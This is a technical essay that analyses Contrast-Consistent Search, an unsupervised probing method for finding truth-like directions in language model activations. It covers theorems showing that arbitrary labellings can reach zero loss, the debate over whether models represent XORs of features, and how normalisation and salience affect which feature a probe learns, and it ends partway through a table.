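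This zero-loss probe has to combine the first word of the question with the answer word. It outputs 1 for "Is" with "Yes" and for "Are" with "No", and 0 for the other two combinations. A probe that only detected "Is" would output 1 for both "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No", which gives a consistency loss of 1.

Each question can be labelled "Yes" or "No", so n questions have 2ⁿ labellings, and Theorem 1 gives a zero-loss probe for each one. The 600 training questions of a typical 2022 experiment have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ labellings, including the correct one, its exact opposite, and the two constant ones, all "Yes" and all "No".

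Only about one in a million of the possible labellings of 600 questions is at least 60% accurate, even under the better-of-two rule. CCS averaged 71% in the 2022 experiments, so training doesn't pick a zero-loss labelling at random. Something besides the loss must lead it to labellings that match the truth, or match something correlated with truth in those datasets. The activations probably account for much of this, since even untrained random directions are more accurate than chance.

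A real probe can only approach a loss of zero, but this doesn't favour the true labelling over the others. If its outputs are 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.0001 for every labelling.

### Theorem 2: relabelling an existing probe

Theorem 2 states that for any probe p and any labelling g, there is another probe with exactly the same loss as p whose answers are g. This applies to trained probes, which have low confidence on some questions and are inconsistent on others. Other labellings can therefore match a truth probe's loss exactly, whatever its pattern of small errors.

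The construction uses exclusive or (XOR), which combines two binary values into one that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to numbers between 0 and 1:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

In a ⊕ b, b is always 0 or 1, with a ⊕ 0 = a and a ⊕ 1 = 1 − a.

Write f(q) for the answer that the original probe gives to question q, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The new probe is

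p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

for both texts of the pair. The bracket is 1 where the probe's answer differs from the wanted label and 0 where they agree. So the new probe keeps its outputs on questions that already have the wanted answer, and replaces p with 1 − p in both halves of every other pair.

To prove the theorem, it is enough to check what this swap does to a single question. The consistency loss becomes

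[(1 − p(x+)) + (1 − p(x-)) − 1]² = [1 − p(x+) − p(x-)]²

The expression inside the square has changed sign, and squaring removes the sign, so the consistency loss is the same as before.

The symmetric confidence loss is the square of the smallest of four numbers: p(x+), p(x-), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x-). The swap exchanges p(x+) with 1 − p(x+) and p(x-) with 1 − p(x-). This only reorders the four numbers, so the smallest one, and therefore the loss, stays the same.

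The swap changes the averaged answer to ½[(1 − p(x+)) + p(x-)], which equals 1 − p̃. An average on one side of 0.5 moves to the other, which reverses the answer without changing the loss. One can apply the swap to any subset of the questions.

### Why the proof uses the symmetric loss

Suppose the probe outputs 0.8 and 0.3 for a question. The second row below shows the swap from Theorem 2. In the third row, the two halves of the pair exchange their outputs instead.

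| | p(x+) | p(x-) | Averaged answer p̃ | Consistency loss | Total, symmetric loss | Total, original loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After the swap | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the exchange | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The symmetric total is 0.05 both before and after the swap, because in both cases the output nearest to 0 or 1 is 0.2 away from it. The original confidence loss measures only closeness to 0, so it depends on the smaller output, which falls from 0.3 to 0.2 in the swap. This reduces the total from 0.10 to 0.05. With the original loss, the swap lowers the total whenever the two outputs add up to more than 1 and raises it whenever they add up to less, regardless of which answer is right. This is why the proof needs the symmetric version.

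The original loss has the same problem. The exchange in the third row also reverses the answer, and it leaves both versions of the loss unchanged because neither depends on which output belongs to which half of the pair. Farquhar and colleagues don't make this argument, but it extends the conclusion of Theorem 2 to the loss that Burns and colleagues trained with.

The published proof has a small gap when p(x+) and p(x-) are equal. The averaged answer is then exactly 0.5 both before and after the swap, so the induced classifier answers "No" both times. The proof incorrectly rewrites "1 − p̃ is greater than 0.5" as "p̃ is at most 0.5" instead of "p̃ is less than 0.5". Theorem 2 as stated therefore fails for constant solutions, where every question is a tie. This makes little practical difference because exact ties should almost never occur in a trained probe.

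### From one missing bit to n missing bits

Burns and colleagues acknowledged uncertainty about which end of the probe means "true". That uncertainty is the special case of swapping every question at once. It is a single bit, and for an accurate probe a few labelled questions would settle it. Theorem 2 shows that the loss leaves a separate bit undetermined for every question, so determining all n bits takes as much information as labelling the whole dataset by hand.

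Negation relates only the two halves of one pair, so nothing in the loss connects the answer about cats with the answer about Paris. The compound statements that Burns and colleagues suggested for finding the "false" group would create such connections, but a simple count suggests they wouldn't isolate truth either. Adding the six "both are true" statements that can be built from the four questions above gives ten items and 1,024 labellings. If the label of every compound has to follow from the labels of its parts, 16 labellings remain, one for each labelling of the original four questions. This rules out the exact opposite of truth on all ten items but still allows the labelling by first word.

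### What is left of the argument for CCS

A low loss is not, by itself, evidence that a probe tracks truth. Keeping the lowest-loss probe from several runs therefore selects the best-optimised probe, whatever it represents. The constant labellings Gorbett and colleagues found even had lower losses than their truth-tracking probes.

As Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly, the theorems don't establish that CCS fails in practice. The proofs don't show that a linear probe can express every labelling, or that training would find an arbitrary labelling if the probe could express it.

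Farquhar and colleagues conclude that if CCS finds truth, it must be because of its inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a learning procedure settle on one solution when others score equally well. These biases could depend on the wording of the prompt, the optimisation algorithm or the choice of model. They see no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge, and they showed by planting irrelevant features in the prompts that the biases can favour something else.

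Like a CCS probe, a probe trained on labelled questions depends on inductive biases when it is applied to new questions, because many different rules fit the same training labels. But a near-zero loss with labels means that the probe is right about the training questions, whereas a CCS probe can reach a near-zero loss and still be wrong about them.

A defender of CCS could reply that the theorems are irrelevant until somebody shows that linear probes can reach these arbitrary solutions. Farquhar and colleagues answer that "the burden of proof really ought to go the other way", since nobody has shown in theory that linear probes should find knowledge without also finding many other things. This seems right as a reply to the original motivation for CCS, which was that a search for consistency would find truth because truth is consistent. It is a weaker reply to the experimental results, which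 don't depend on that inference. Burns and colleagues themselves suggested that CCS may work partly because truth is a salient feature, which is a claim about inductive biases.

The post gives more than 95% confidence that CCS is unlikely to help directly with implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confidence that the same is true of the wider family of unsupervised consistency-based methods.

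### Are there only a few truth-like features?

The theorems don't rule out the premise that few features share truth's consistency, if the premise is about language models rather than the loss. The theorems cover every possible rule for assigning numbers to texts, but a model's activations may encode only a few of those rules in a simple way.

Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper, has defended this version. Burns expects that a future model with superhuman knowledge would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, such as whether a statement is true and whether a human would call it true. It probably wouldn't represent what one celebrity thinks of each statement unless prompted to. A refined CCS could then list all the candidates, and Burns imagines that one to three bits of extra information would be enough to pick out the right one. He thinks that even needing ten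 bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, wouldn't matter much. By comparison, choosing among all labellings of 600 questions takes 600 bits.

The extra information can be obtained without labels. For example, questions that no human can answer could distinguish a feature for "what a human would say" from a feature for the model's own view, because the first should stay near 0.5 while the second should be close to 0 or 1.

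Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short or easy to check. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what is true according to different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Models can also store many more features than their activations have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, which is known as superposition. Some of these features may appear only under particular prompts, so a list made with one prompt could leave out the model's own knowledge.

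They also argue that the simulated believers needn't be human. A very capable model might represent the views of another such system, or of a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the point in question. It could have reason to represent the near-copy, because imagining what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. This is a serious problem for Burns's test, because a simulated expert can be just as confident as the model on questions that humans can't answer.

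These are conceptual arguments, and Farquhar and colleagues say they have no solid empirical evidence against the "few features" hypothesis. They looked for some by building a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to see whether CCS would recover those beliefs. It mostly produced inconsistent predictors with low accuracy. They suggest several possible reasons, including a bug and the limits of Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Most of them still gave a 90–95% probability that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, and one gave 75%. Canavan and colleagues later found that CCS predictions matched political leaning more than factual correctness, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a statement's political leaning isn't the same as a simulated person's belief about whether it is true.

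The best-known evidence for many features is also disputed. One follow-up experiment trained CCS probes one after another, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found more than 20 with similar accuracy. Burns replied that these probes might all sort the questions into roughly the same two groups. If two clusters of points are far apart in a high-dimensional space, many different planes will separate them. The hypothesis depends on the number of different labellings rather than the number of directions.

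Accuracy figures can't show which labelling a probe has learned. Two probes that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of the labelled questions, but they could still disagree on questions that nobody can label, which are the ones CCS was meant for.

In the same experiment, after the direction joining the average activations for true and false texts was removed, neither CCS nor a supervised probe could do better than chance. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature. That inference looks weak, because removing this direction makes the two averages coincide, which leaves a linear probe little information for telling the groups apart, however many features distinguished them before.

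Even a short list would help only if the model's own knowledge were on it. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a central point of disagreement with the 2022 paper. They think nothing in that paper shows that CCS recovered what the model knows rather than what some simulated entity believes, since both could match human labels most of the time. They say an objective way to tell whether the recovered features include the model's own knowledge would substantially change their minds. They also find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the beliefs they simulate. A method could then search for the difference, but they tried to design one and failed.

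## Can a linear probe reach these arbitrary solutions?

The theorems allow a probe to be any rule that assigns probabilities to texts, but CCS trains only linear probes. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised this objection in the comments under the post by Farquhar and colleagues. In the post's experiment, both texts of a pair end in the same irrelevant word, "banana" for half of the questions and "shed" for the other half. CCS then often learns to sort the questions by that word. Marks didn't see how this could happen, because a probe that detects "banana" has a high CCS loss.

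A banana detector outputs 1 for both halves of a banana pair and 0 for both halves of a shed pair. The consistency loss is (1 + 1 − 1)² = 1 for banana pairs and (0 + 0 − 1)² = 1 for shed pairs. The symmetric confidence loss is 0 for both, so the total is 1 per pair, five times the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. (Under the original confidence loss, banana pairs have a total loss of 2.) The averaged answer is also 0.5 for every question, so the detector wouldn't sort the questions by their last word.

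Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe had learned something else, namely the XOR of the last word and the appended answer:

| End of the text | Banana detector | XOR probe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes banana | 1 | 1 |
| No banana | 1 | 0 |
| Yes shed | 0 | 0 |
| No shed | 0 | 1 |

The XOR probe has zero loss, and its averaged answer is 1 for banana questions and 0 for shed questions. It is the probe from Theorem 1, with each question labelled by its last word.

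A linear probe can't compute an XOR from its two inputs. Let a be +1 if the text answers "Yes" and −1 if it answers "No", and let w be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". A linear score αa + βw + c would have to be positive when a and w are equal and negative when they differ. The two scores for equal values sum to 2c, and so do the two scores for different values, so c would have to be both positive and negative. No such score exists, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. The XOR probe is therefore possible only if the language model has already computed the XOR and represents it along its own direction. Shah claimed that models do this.

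### A toy model

With values of +1 and −1, XOR becomes multiplication, because a·w is 1 when a and w agree and −1 when they differ. Let y be +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". A text is true exactly when its appended answer matches the right one, so its truth value is a·y.

Now suppose that a text's activation vector has only four coordinates: a, w, a·w and a·y. The two halves of a pair have the same w and y but opposite values of a. A probe with a weight of 2 on one coordinate, and no other weights or bias, then behaves as follows:

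| Coordinate | Value in x+ | Value in x- | Symmetric CCS loss | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | 0.014 | "Yes" to everything |
| w | w | w | 0.594 | 0.5 for everything |
| a·w | w | −w | 0.014 | "Yes" for banana, "No" for shed |
| a·y | y | −y | 0.014 | The right answer |

The coordinate w gives Marks's banana detector, which the consistency loss penalises heavily. The coordinate a gives a constant labelling, which normalisation is meant to remove. That leaves a·w and a·y, which have the same form. Truth is itself an XOR of the appended answer with a property of the question. Shah made the same point about film reviews, where the intended probe has to combine the sentiment of the review with the answer word. Excluding XORs from the search therefore can't fix CCS, because it would also exclude truth.

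What can separate the two is salience. Suppose the model writes a·w at scale s and a·y at scale t, and write A and B for these scales multiplied by the probe's weights. The projections of the two texts are then Aw + By and −(Aw + By). These are exact opposites, so the consistency loss is zero whatever A and B are. If the last word is unrelated to the right answer and both are balanced, w and y agree on half of the questions, and the average loss is

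L = ½ g(A + B) + ½ g(A − B), where g(z) = σ(−|z|)²

Exchanging A and B doesn't change L, so the loss doesn't favour truth. The loss does penalise a mixture of the two. For example, if A equals B, half of the questions get a projection of zero and so an output of 0.5.

The derivatives of L show that gradient descent with small steps makes the larger of |A| and |B| grow and the smaller one shrink. In this toy model, the probe therefore learns whichever feature had the larger projection at the random start. The distractor is learned from half of the starting points if the two features are equally salient, and from about 70% if the distractor is twice as salient.

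Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which would greatly strengthen the tendency to find the more salient feature. The loss falls faster for that feature, so the selected run will usually be one that found it. If a distractor is twice as salient as truth, the chance that all ten runs find truth is about five in a million. The same selection would favour truth if truth were more salient.

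### Do language models represent such XORs?

It makes sense for a model to compute a·y, since knowing whether an answer is correct is useful, but it is much less clear why a model would compute a·w. Marks considered the idea that models represent XORs of arbitrary features "absolutely bonkers" and argued against it.

Suppose someone trains a labelled probe to detect a feature a, using only texts in which another feature b is constant. On those texts a and a·b carry the same information, so if both are equally salient, the probe will give them equal weight. On texts where b has the other value, the two contributions cancel, and accuracy falls to 50%. This should happen for every b that differs between the training and test texts, but in practice labelled probes often transfer fairly well.

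In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) tried to refute the idea but confirmed it in every case tested. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 statements about which country a city is in, half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest, and took the layer-14 activations at the final full stop. This gives three features: whether the text begins with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. The pair "Alice" and "not" matters most, because it is hard to think of any use for their XOR.

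Linear probes trained with labels classified the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly. Marks trained them on 80% of the statements and measured accuracy on the rest. The held-out test matters because there were fewer training statements (2,400) than entries in an activation vector (5,120), so a perfect fit to the training statements would mean little. The result also held when the name came at the end of the text. It held again for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", which is close to the disputed experiment.

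In another test, Marks imitated the normalisation step of CCS by subtracting the mean of the negated statements from each negated statement, and the mean of the statements without "not" from each of those. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still classify the XOR of "not" with "Alice" or with truth.

Shah answered the transfer argument by proposing that basic features are usually more salient than their XORs. A labelled probe would then rely mostly on the basic feature, and the XOR would only weaken its confidence on new texts. Marks's data fit this to some extent. The features "not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones.

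This difference in salience protects CCS less than it protects a labelled probe. Normalisation removes the appended answer as a basic feature, and the consistency loss penalises a probe that uses only the last word. The XOR of the appended answer and the last word then competes mainly with truth, which is also an XOR in this set-up.

The follow-up evidence is thin. One commenter under Marks's post tried the XOR of "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in an unnamed internal model. Probes got above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. A probe can get about 75% without an XOR direction by detecting whether at least one of the features is present. Another commenter found that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, XOR probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training. Both reports are informal, and the first commenter expressed low confidence in their result.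 The reports suggest that "models represent all XORs" is too strong. This is consistent with Shah's original position, which made the claim only for the disputed experiment and guessed that the pattern was common.

The evidence is better for the XOR of truth with negation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that, in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, true and false statements without "not" separate along a different direction from negated ones. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 without "not" and −1 with it. Two coordinates, t and t·n, are enough to produce this pattern, because the truth direction is their sum for statements without "not" and their difference for negated ones.

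In some models t·n outweighs t. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a truth axis to statements without "not" in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On new statements of the same kind, the axis scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 98.1% of the time. On negated statements it did so only 7.9% of the time, so it usually ranked them backwards. The study then computed, without using the labels, the top component of the differences between paired true and false statements, with some pairs negated and some not. This component had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the t·n direction but only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

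This result shows that an XOR can be more salient than truth, and that a label-free method very similar to CRC-TPC then picks the XOR. It isn't evidence about arbitrary XORs, because t·n has a natural meaning. It represents whether the statement would be true without the "not", which a model plausibly works out first. The pairs also differ in a content word instead of an appended answer.

### Useful computation or by-product?

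Shah suggested that XORs could be useful. If a model has separate directions for a, b and a·b, its later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b with a single linear step. A commenter added that early layers can't determine which combinations a text will require, so it may be useful to compute many of them in advance and discard most later.

The alternative is that XORs are by-products. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that if an untrained layer with random weights is wide enough, and only a few of its input features are present at a time, a linear probe can read from its output whether any two given features are both present, with a small error. For features a and b that are each 0 or 1, the XOR is a + b − 2(a AND b), so a probe that can read a, b and their AND can also read their XOR. Hänni and colleagues propose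 this as an explanation of Marks's findings. If they are right, a probe can detect XORs that the model never uses.

Marks had tested a version of this by shuffling the weights within each parameter of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys whatever the model learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but a probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% baseline. This counts against the idea that random computation is enough to make XORs readable, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing for a network of a specific size. In a small simulation, Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, found that random layers made XORs readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Activations in a trained language model may well have this redundancy.

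Marks gave the most weight to a middle position, in which the model computes many useful features and some happen to correlate with a combination of a and b. A probe can then add up these weak signals. That would explain why the XOR disappears in a shuffled network, which doesn't compute anything useful. But Marks was not satisfied with this explanation either, since the weak signals would have to add up to near-perfect accuracy for two features chosen almost at random. Another proposal is interference. If the model systematically computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, a probe can use the difference.

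CCS is affected by whether an XOR is present and how salient it is, regardless of whether the model uses it. The explanations for the XOR still matter because they affect how salient we should expect it to be. An XOR that is a by-product should usually be weak, but one that is a useful feature could be strong.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives an example of a weak XOR. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. XORs could also be read linearly from the trained network, but they required larger weights. Based on the published coefficients, which combine the outputs of four groups of neurons, the weight vector for an XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input. Weight decay would therefore push a labelled probe towards the single input. It would do less to push CCS away from a·w, because the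 single inputs have a high loss or normalisation removes them.

### Fitting any labelling when there are few questions

When the training set is small, a probe can fit a spurious feature even if the model doesn't represent it at all. This follows from counting dimensions alone.

As noted for the ablation, the normalised vectors of n contrast pairs usually span 2n − 2 dimensions if they have enough entries. With a suitable θ, the probe can then give the training texts any projections that sum to zero over the "Yes" texts and separately over the "No" texts.

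Now pick any labelling with k questions labelled "Yes" and m labelled "No", where neither number is zero. Choose these projections, with c a positive number:

| Label | Projection of x+ | Projection of x- |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | c/k | −c/k |
| "No" | −c/m | c/m |

The x+ column sums to k·c/k − m·c/m = 0, and so does the x- column, so a suitable θ exists. This probe is perfectly consistent and gives the chosen answers. As c grows, its outputs approach 0 and 1 and its loss approaches zero. For example, if three of four questions have the label "Yes", the projections of the x+ texts could be 5, 5, 5 and −15.

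The two constant labellings are the only exceptions. A probe that labelled everything "Yes" would need to give each x+ a larger projection than its x-, which is impossible because both sets of projections sum to zero.

GPT-J has 4,096 entries per activation vector, so this works for up to 2,049 pairs. The 2022 experiments usually used 600 training pairs, far below that limit. A linear probe on GPT-J can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero training loss with almost any of the 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ labellings of those pairs.

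UnifiedQA's hidden states have only 1,024 entries, so the limit is 513 pairs. With 600 pairs, the argument no longer guarantees a loss near zero, but it still guarantees the answers, because they depend only on the 600 differences h(x+) − h(x-), which span at most 599 dimensions.

Training one probe on all nine or so prompt variants of 600 questions would give it about 5,400 pairs, too many for the guarantee to hold in either model. But variants of the same question probably produce similar activations, and any labelling of the questions gives them the same answer, so nine variants constrain the probe less than nine separate questions would.

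This shows that such probes exist, but training may not find them. Many of the directions have very little variance, so a probe needs large weights to use them, and nothing in the loss pulls training towards any particular arbitrary labelling. It seems more likely that a salient direction determines most of the answers early in training. Training can then use the spare dimensions to make those answers more consistent and confident on the training questions. This kind of overfitting would give a very low training loss and a much higher loss on new questions.

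### What Roger found in trained probes

Roger tested this in 2023 with UnifiedQA and GPT-J, training each probe from ten random starting points. The experiments used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so the information was available to a probe.

The loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than always outputting 0.4. On COPA, UnifiedQA's averaged answers were mostly near 0 or 1 for the training questions, but around 0.5 for many test questions. The probe often rated both answers to those test questions as very likely true, or both as very likely false, rather than being unsure. For example, outputs of 0.95 and 0.90 give a symmetric loss of 0.725, but the averaged answer is 0.525, which still counts as "Yes". Accuracy can therefore stay high while the probe contradicts itself. Without weight decay, the test loss was much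 worse and accuracy fell somewhat.

Collin Burns replied that the difference between training and test questions isn't very important here, because CCS needs no labels and one can always add the questions one cares about to the training set. This is a fair defence of the method's accuracy, but a low loss on those questions wouldn't show that the answers are right. With few enough questions, a probe can reach a low training loss on almost any set of answers. Testing whether the probe is really consistent requires new questions, or far more training questions than dimensions.

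Other results make it unlikely that CCS mostly fits noise. Roger trained a single probe on all the datasets a model could handle, and it was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. Probes trained from different starting points also found similar directions on the datasets where CCS worked well. Whatever these probes found was a fairly stable property of the activations.

But much of the accuracy doesn't come from training. Probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets when scored in the better of their two orientations. Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well with most models and datasets.

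The toy model gives one reason why random probes can do well. A random probe's answers follow whichever feature has the larger projection onto it. If truth and one unrelated distractor are equally salient, half of the random probes are always right and the other half are right 50% of the time, for an average of 75%. This matches Roger's figure only by coincidence, but the model illustrates how the accuracy of random probes depends on the salience of truth. Training never changes any answers in the toy model, whereas real training improves them. Real activations contain many weaker features, which a random probe mixes in and training presumably suppresses.

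CCS can also fail to find truth when a probe trained on labels succeeds. When Roger added a suffix such as "That's right!" to the texts, CCS accuracy at GPT-J's last layer sometimes dropped sharply, but logistic regression did as well as before. CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier. The logistic regression result shows that a linear probe could still represent truth at the last layer, so the failure came from which probe CCS selected.

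Roger also ran the experiment with successive probes at right angles to one another. After 20 rounds, the average accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Roger concluded that choosing among so many truth-like directions could be hard, whereas Burns suspected that they all give roughly the same classification.

A simple calculation supports Burns on this point. Suppose a cluster of true texts and a cluster of false texts have the same spread in every direction, and each centre is six standard deviations from the midpoint between them. We can choose 20 directions at right angles to one another that all make the same angle with the line through the centres. Along each of them, the centres are 6/√20 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations from the midpoint, which is enough for 91% accuracy, so a single feature can produce 20 accurate probes.

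Any two of these probes would still disagree on about 16% of the texts, because the noise along their directions is independent. Counting disagreements therefore can't settle whether the 20 probes represent one feature or several. It would be better to check whether the disagreements depend on something recognisable, such as the topic of the question or its last word. If they look random, Burns is probably right.

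## What does normalising the contrast pairs remove?

Whole-dataset normalisation stops a linear probe from giving every training question the same answer. It doesn't rule out any other labelling, including those that follow a distractor, and it weakens the truth signal when the right answers are mostly "Yes" or mostly "No".

The constant labelling is the most obvious spurious solution. Suppose a probe outputs 0.99 for every text that ends in "Yes" and 0.01 for every text that ends in "No". Its loss is only 0.0001, but its averaged answer is 0.99 for every question. Burns and colleagues wanted normalisation to remove this solution. Canavan and colleagues think the answer word probably accounts for most of the difference before normalisation. Since CCS tends to find salient features, it would then usually find the answer word. Shah guessed that without normalisation, nearly all the distractor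 experiments would have produced detectors of the answer word.

### Why a linear probe can't answer "Yes" to everything

The number that goes into the sigmoid, θ · h(x) + b, is called the logit. It is positive when the probe's output is above 0.5 and negative when the output is below 0.5. Subtracting μ+ makes the vectors h(x+) average to zero, and subtracting μ- does the same for h(x-). Therefore

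mean logit over all x+ = θ · 0 + b = b

mean logit over all x- = θ · 0 + b = b

A probe that detects the answer word must give a positive logit for every x+, which requires b > 0, and a negative logit for every x-, which requires b < 0, so no such probe exists. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out the all-"No" version.

The induced classifier could also answer "Yes" when both outputs are above 0.5, as long as p(x+) is larger. It can't do so for every question either, because the centred projections sum to zero in each half, as noted for small training sets.

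Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), proved more generally that two classes of vectors have the same mean if and only if no linear predictor of the class can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant predictor. After centring, the vectors for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts both have a mean of zero, so this result applies to them.

This theorem applies to convex losses, such as the one used in logistic regression. The CCS loss isn't convex, so the averaging argument above is still necessary. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy either. For example, suppose the projection of x+ is 1 for nine questions out of ten and −9 for the tenth, and the projection of x- has the opposite values. Both means are zero, but the sign of the projection still identifies the answer word 90% of the time.

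### Where the proof stops

The same example shows that centring excludes only constant labellings, which are two of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings of 600 questions. By the earlier dimension count, a linear probe with enough entries can usually still fit every other labelling, including one with "Yes" for 599 questions.

The proof also requires the probe to be linear. Burns and colleagues mention that nonlinear probes can work too, but a nonlinear probe may still recover the answer word after centring. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always 0 or 1. It is 1 for 60% of the "Yes" texts and 40% of the "No" texts, so guessing the answer word from this entry is right 60% of the time. Centring turns these values into −0.6 and 0.4 for "Yes" texts, and −0.4 and 0.6 for "No" texts. A nonlinear probe can now identify the answer word every time, because the two kinds of text no longer share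 any values.

*Oracle LEACE*, a post by the AI research group EleutherAI, warns about this effect. It describes the smallest edit that hides a class from linear predictors when we know the class of every vector. For two classes of equal size, the edit moves each class halfway towards the other's mean. This is the same as centring, apart from a shift common to all the vectors, which the bias b can absorb. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited vectors often detected the class better than networks trained on the original vectors.

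A third gap in the proof is that it does not cover new questions, because μ+ and μ- are averages over a particular set. If new texts have a different average difference between "Yes" and "No", subtracting the old means leaves the same extra vector in every new pair. A probe sensitive to this vector may then give all the new questions the same answer. Burns and colleagues avoid this in their transfer tests by normalising each dataset separately, and Laurito and colleagues compute new means for their test sets.

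Freshly computed means, however, make the answer to a question depend on which other questions are in the set. With only one question, each text's vector is its own mean, so both normalised vectors are zero and the averaged answer is 0.5. A probe meant for single questions therefore has to use stored means.

*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of problems with the original code, notes that the code normalised the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and calls this bad practice that could cause overfitting. Normalising first also means that the proof is exact only for the two sets combined, although the means of a random training set should be close to zero.

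Gorbett and colleagues found trained probes that had converged to a constant labelling, so at least one condition of the proof must have failed in their set-up.

### Centring the toy model

The toy model from the previous section shows what survives. Its coordinates are a (the appended answer), w (the last word, "banana" or "shed"), a·w and a·y (whether the text is true). If both last words and both right answers are equally common, centring has the following effect:

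| Coordinate | Mean over x+ | Mean over x- | Centred value in x+ | Centred value in x- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 0 | 0 | w | w |
| a·w | 0 | 0 | w | −w |
| a·y | 0 | 0 | y | −y |

Centring removes the coordinate a, so a linear probe can no longer label everything "Yes". It leaves the other three coordinates unchanged, so a·w and a·y both still give a perfectly consistent probe.

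Normalising removes the answer word only from the average of the data. Among the banana questions, a·w equals a, so a linear probe trained on those questions alone can detect "Yes" perfectly, but it would be wrong on every shed question. A nonlinear probe can detect "Yes" on both kinds of question by multiplying w by a·w. Since w² is 1, the product is a, and the all-"Yes" solution is available again.

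### What remains in general

Laurito and colleagues derived a similar result for a model that adds up feature vectors, without requiring the features to be XORs. In simpler notation, the difference between the two halves of a pair is

φ(x+) − φ(x-) = D + I(w) + y[T + J(w)]

D is the difference between "Yes" and "No" that is common to all questions. I(w) is an additional difference between "Yes" and "No" that depends on the last word. T is the difference between a true text and a false one, and J(w) is the part of that difference that depends on the last word. As before, y is +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No".

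If the right answers are balanced for both last words, the truth terms cancel in the average:

mean difference = D + ½[I(banana) + I(shed)]

Subtracting this leaves

h(x+) − h(x-) = y[T + J(w)] + ½w[I(banana) − I(shed)]

Normalisation removes D completely, but it removes I(w) only if I(w) is the same for both words. For an XOR, I(shed) is the negative of I(banana), so normalisation removes none of the interaction.

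Other interactions partly survive normalisation. Suppose the model has a coordinate that is 1 only for texts ending in "Yes banana". After centring, its value for the x+ texts is ½ for banana and −½ for shed, and its value for the x- texts is always 0. A probe with a weight of 8 on this coordinate and −2 on w gives projections of 2w for x+ and −2w for x-. It therefore behaves exactly like a probe on a·w, although the model has no XOR coordinate.

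The J(w) term can also cause a probe to make errors. If truth has the opposite sign along some direction for banana and shed questions, a probe on that direction will classify one group correctly and the other incorrectly. Laurito and colleagues note that a probe can achieve a low CCS loss using any of the remaining terms, and that CCS is biased towards the most salient ones. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that much of the variation in CCS's performance comes from datasets that don't isolate exactly one contrastive feature.

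Centring the banana questions and the shed questions separately would also remove the interaction term I(w) from the pair differences, because I(w) is constant within each group. Normalising within clusters is meant to do this without knowing the groups in advance. But if the groups are the questions whose right answer is "Yes" and those whose right answer is "No", yT is also constant within each group, so centring removes the truth term too.

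Shah objected to fixing CCS with more normalisation because truth is itself an interaction with the answer word. Any successful normalisation therefore has to remove some interactions and keep others, and the form of an interaction doesn't show whether it should be removed.

### When most of the right answers are "Yes"

Whole-dataset centring can already remove some or all of the truth feature. Suppose the right answer is "Yes" for a share q of the questions. In the toy model, the mean of a·y over the x+ texts is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. After centring, its value in x+ is

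1 − (2q − 1) = 2(1 − q) if the right answer is "Yes"

−1 − (2q − 1) = −2q if the right answer is "No"

The values in x- are the negatives of those in x+, so the coordinate stays perfectly consistent. Its mean absolute value is q × 2(1 − q) + (1 − q) × 2q = 4q(1 − q).

| Share q of "Yes" answers | Value in x+, right answer "Yes" | Value in x+, right answer "No" | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
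| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
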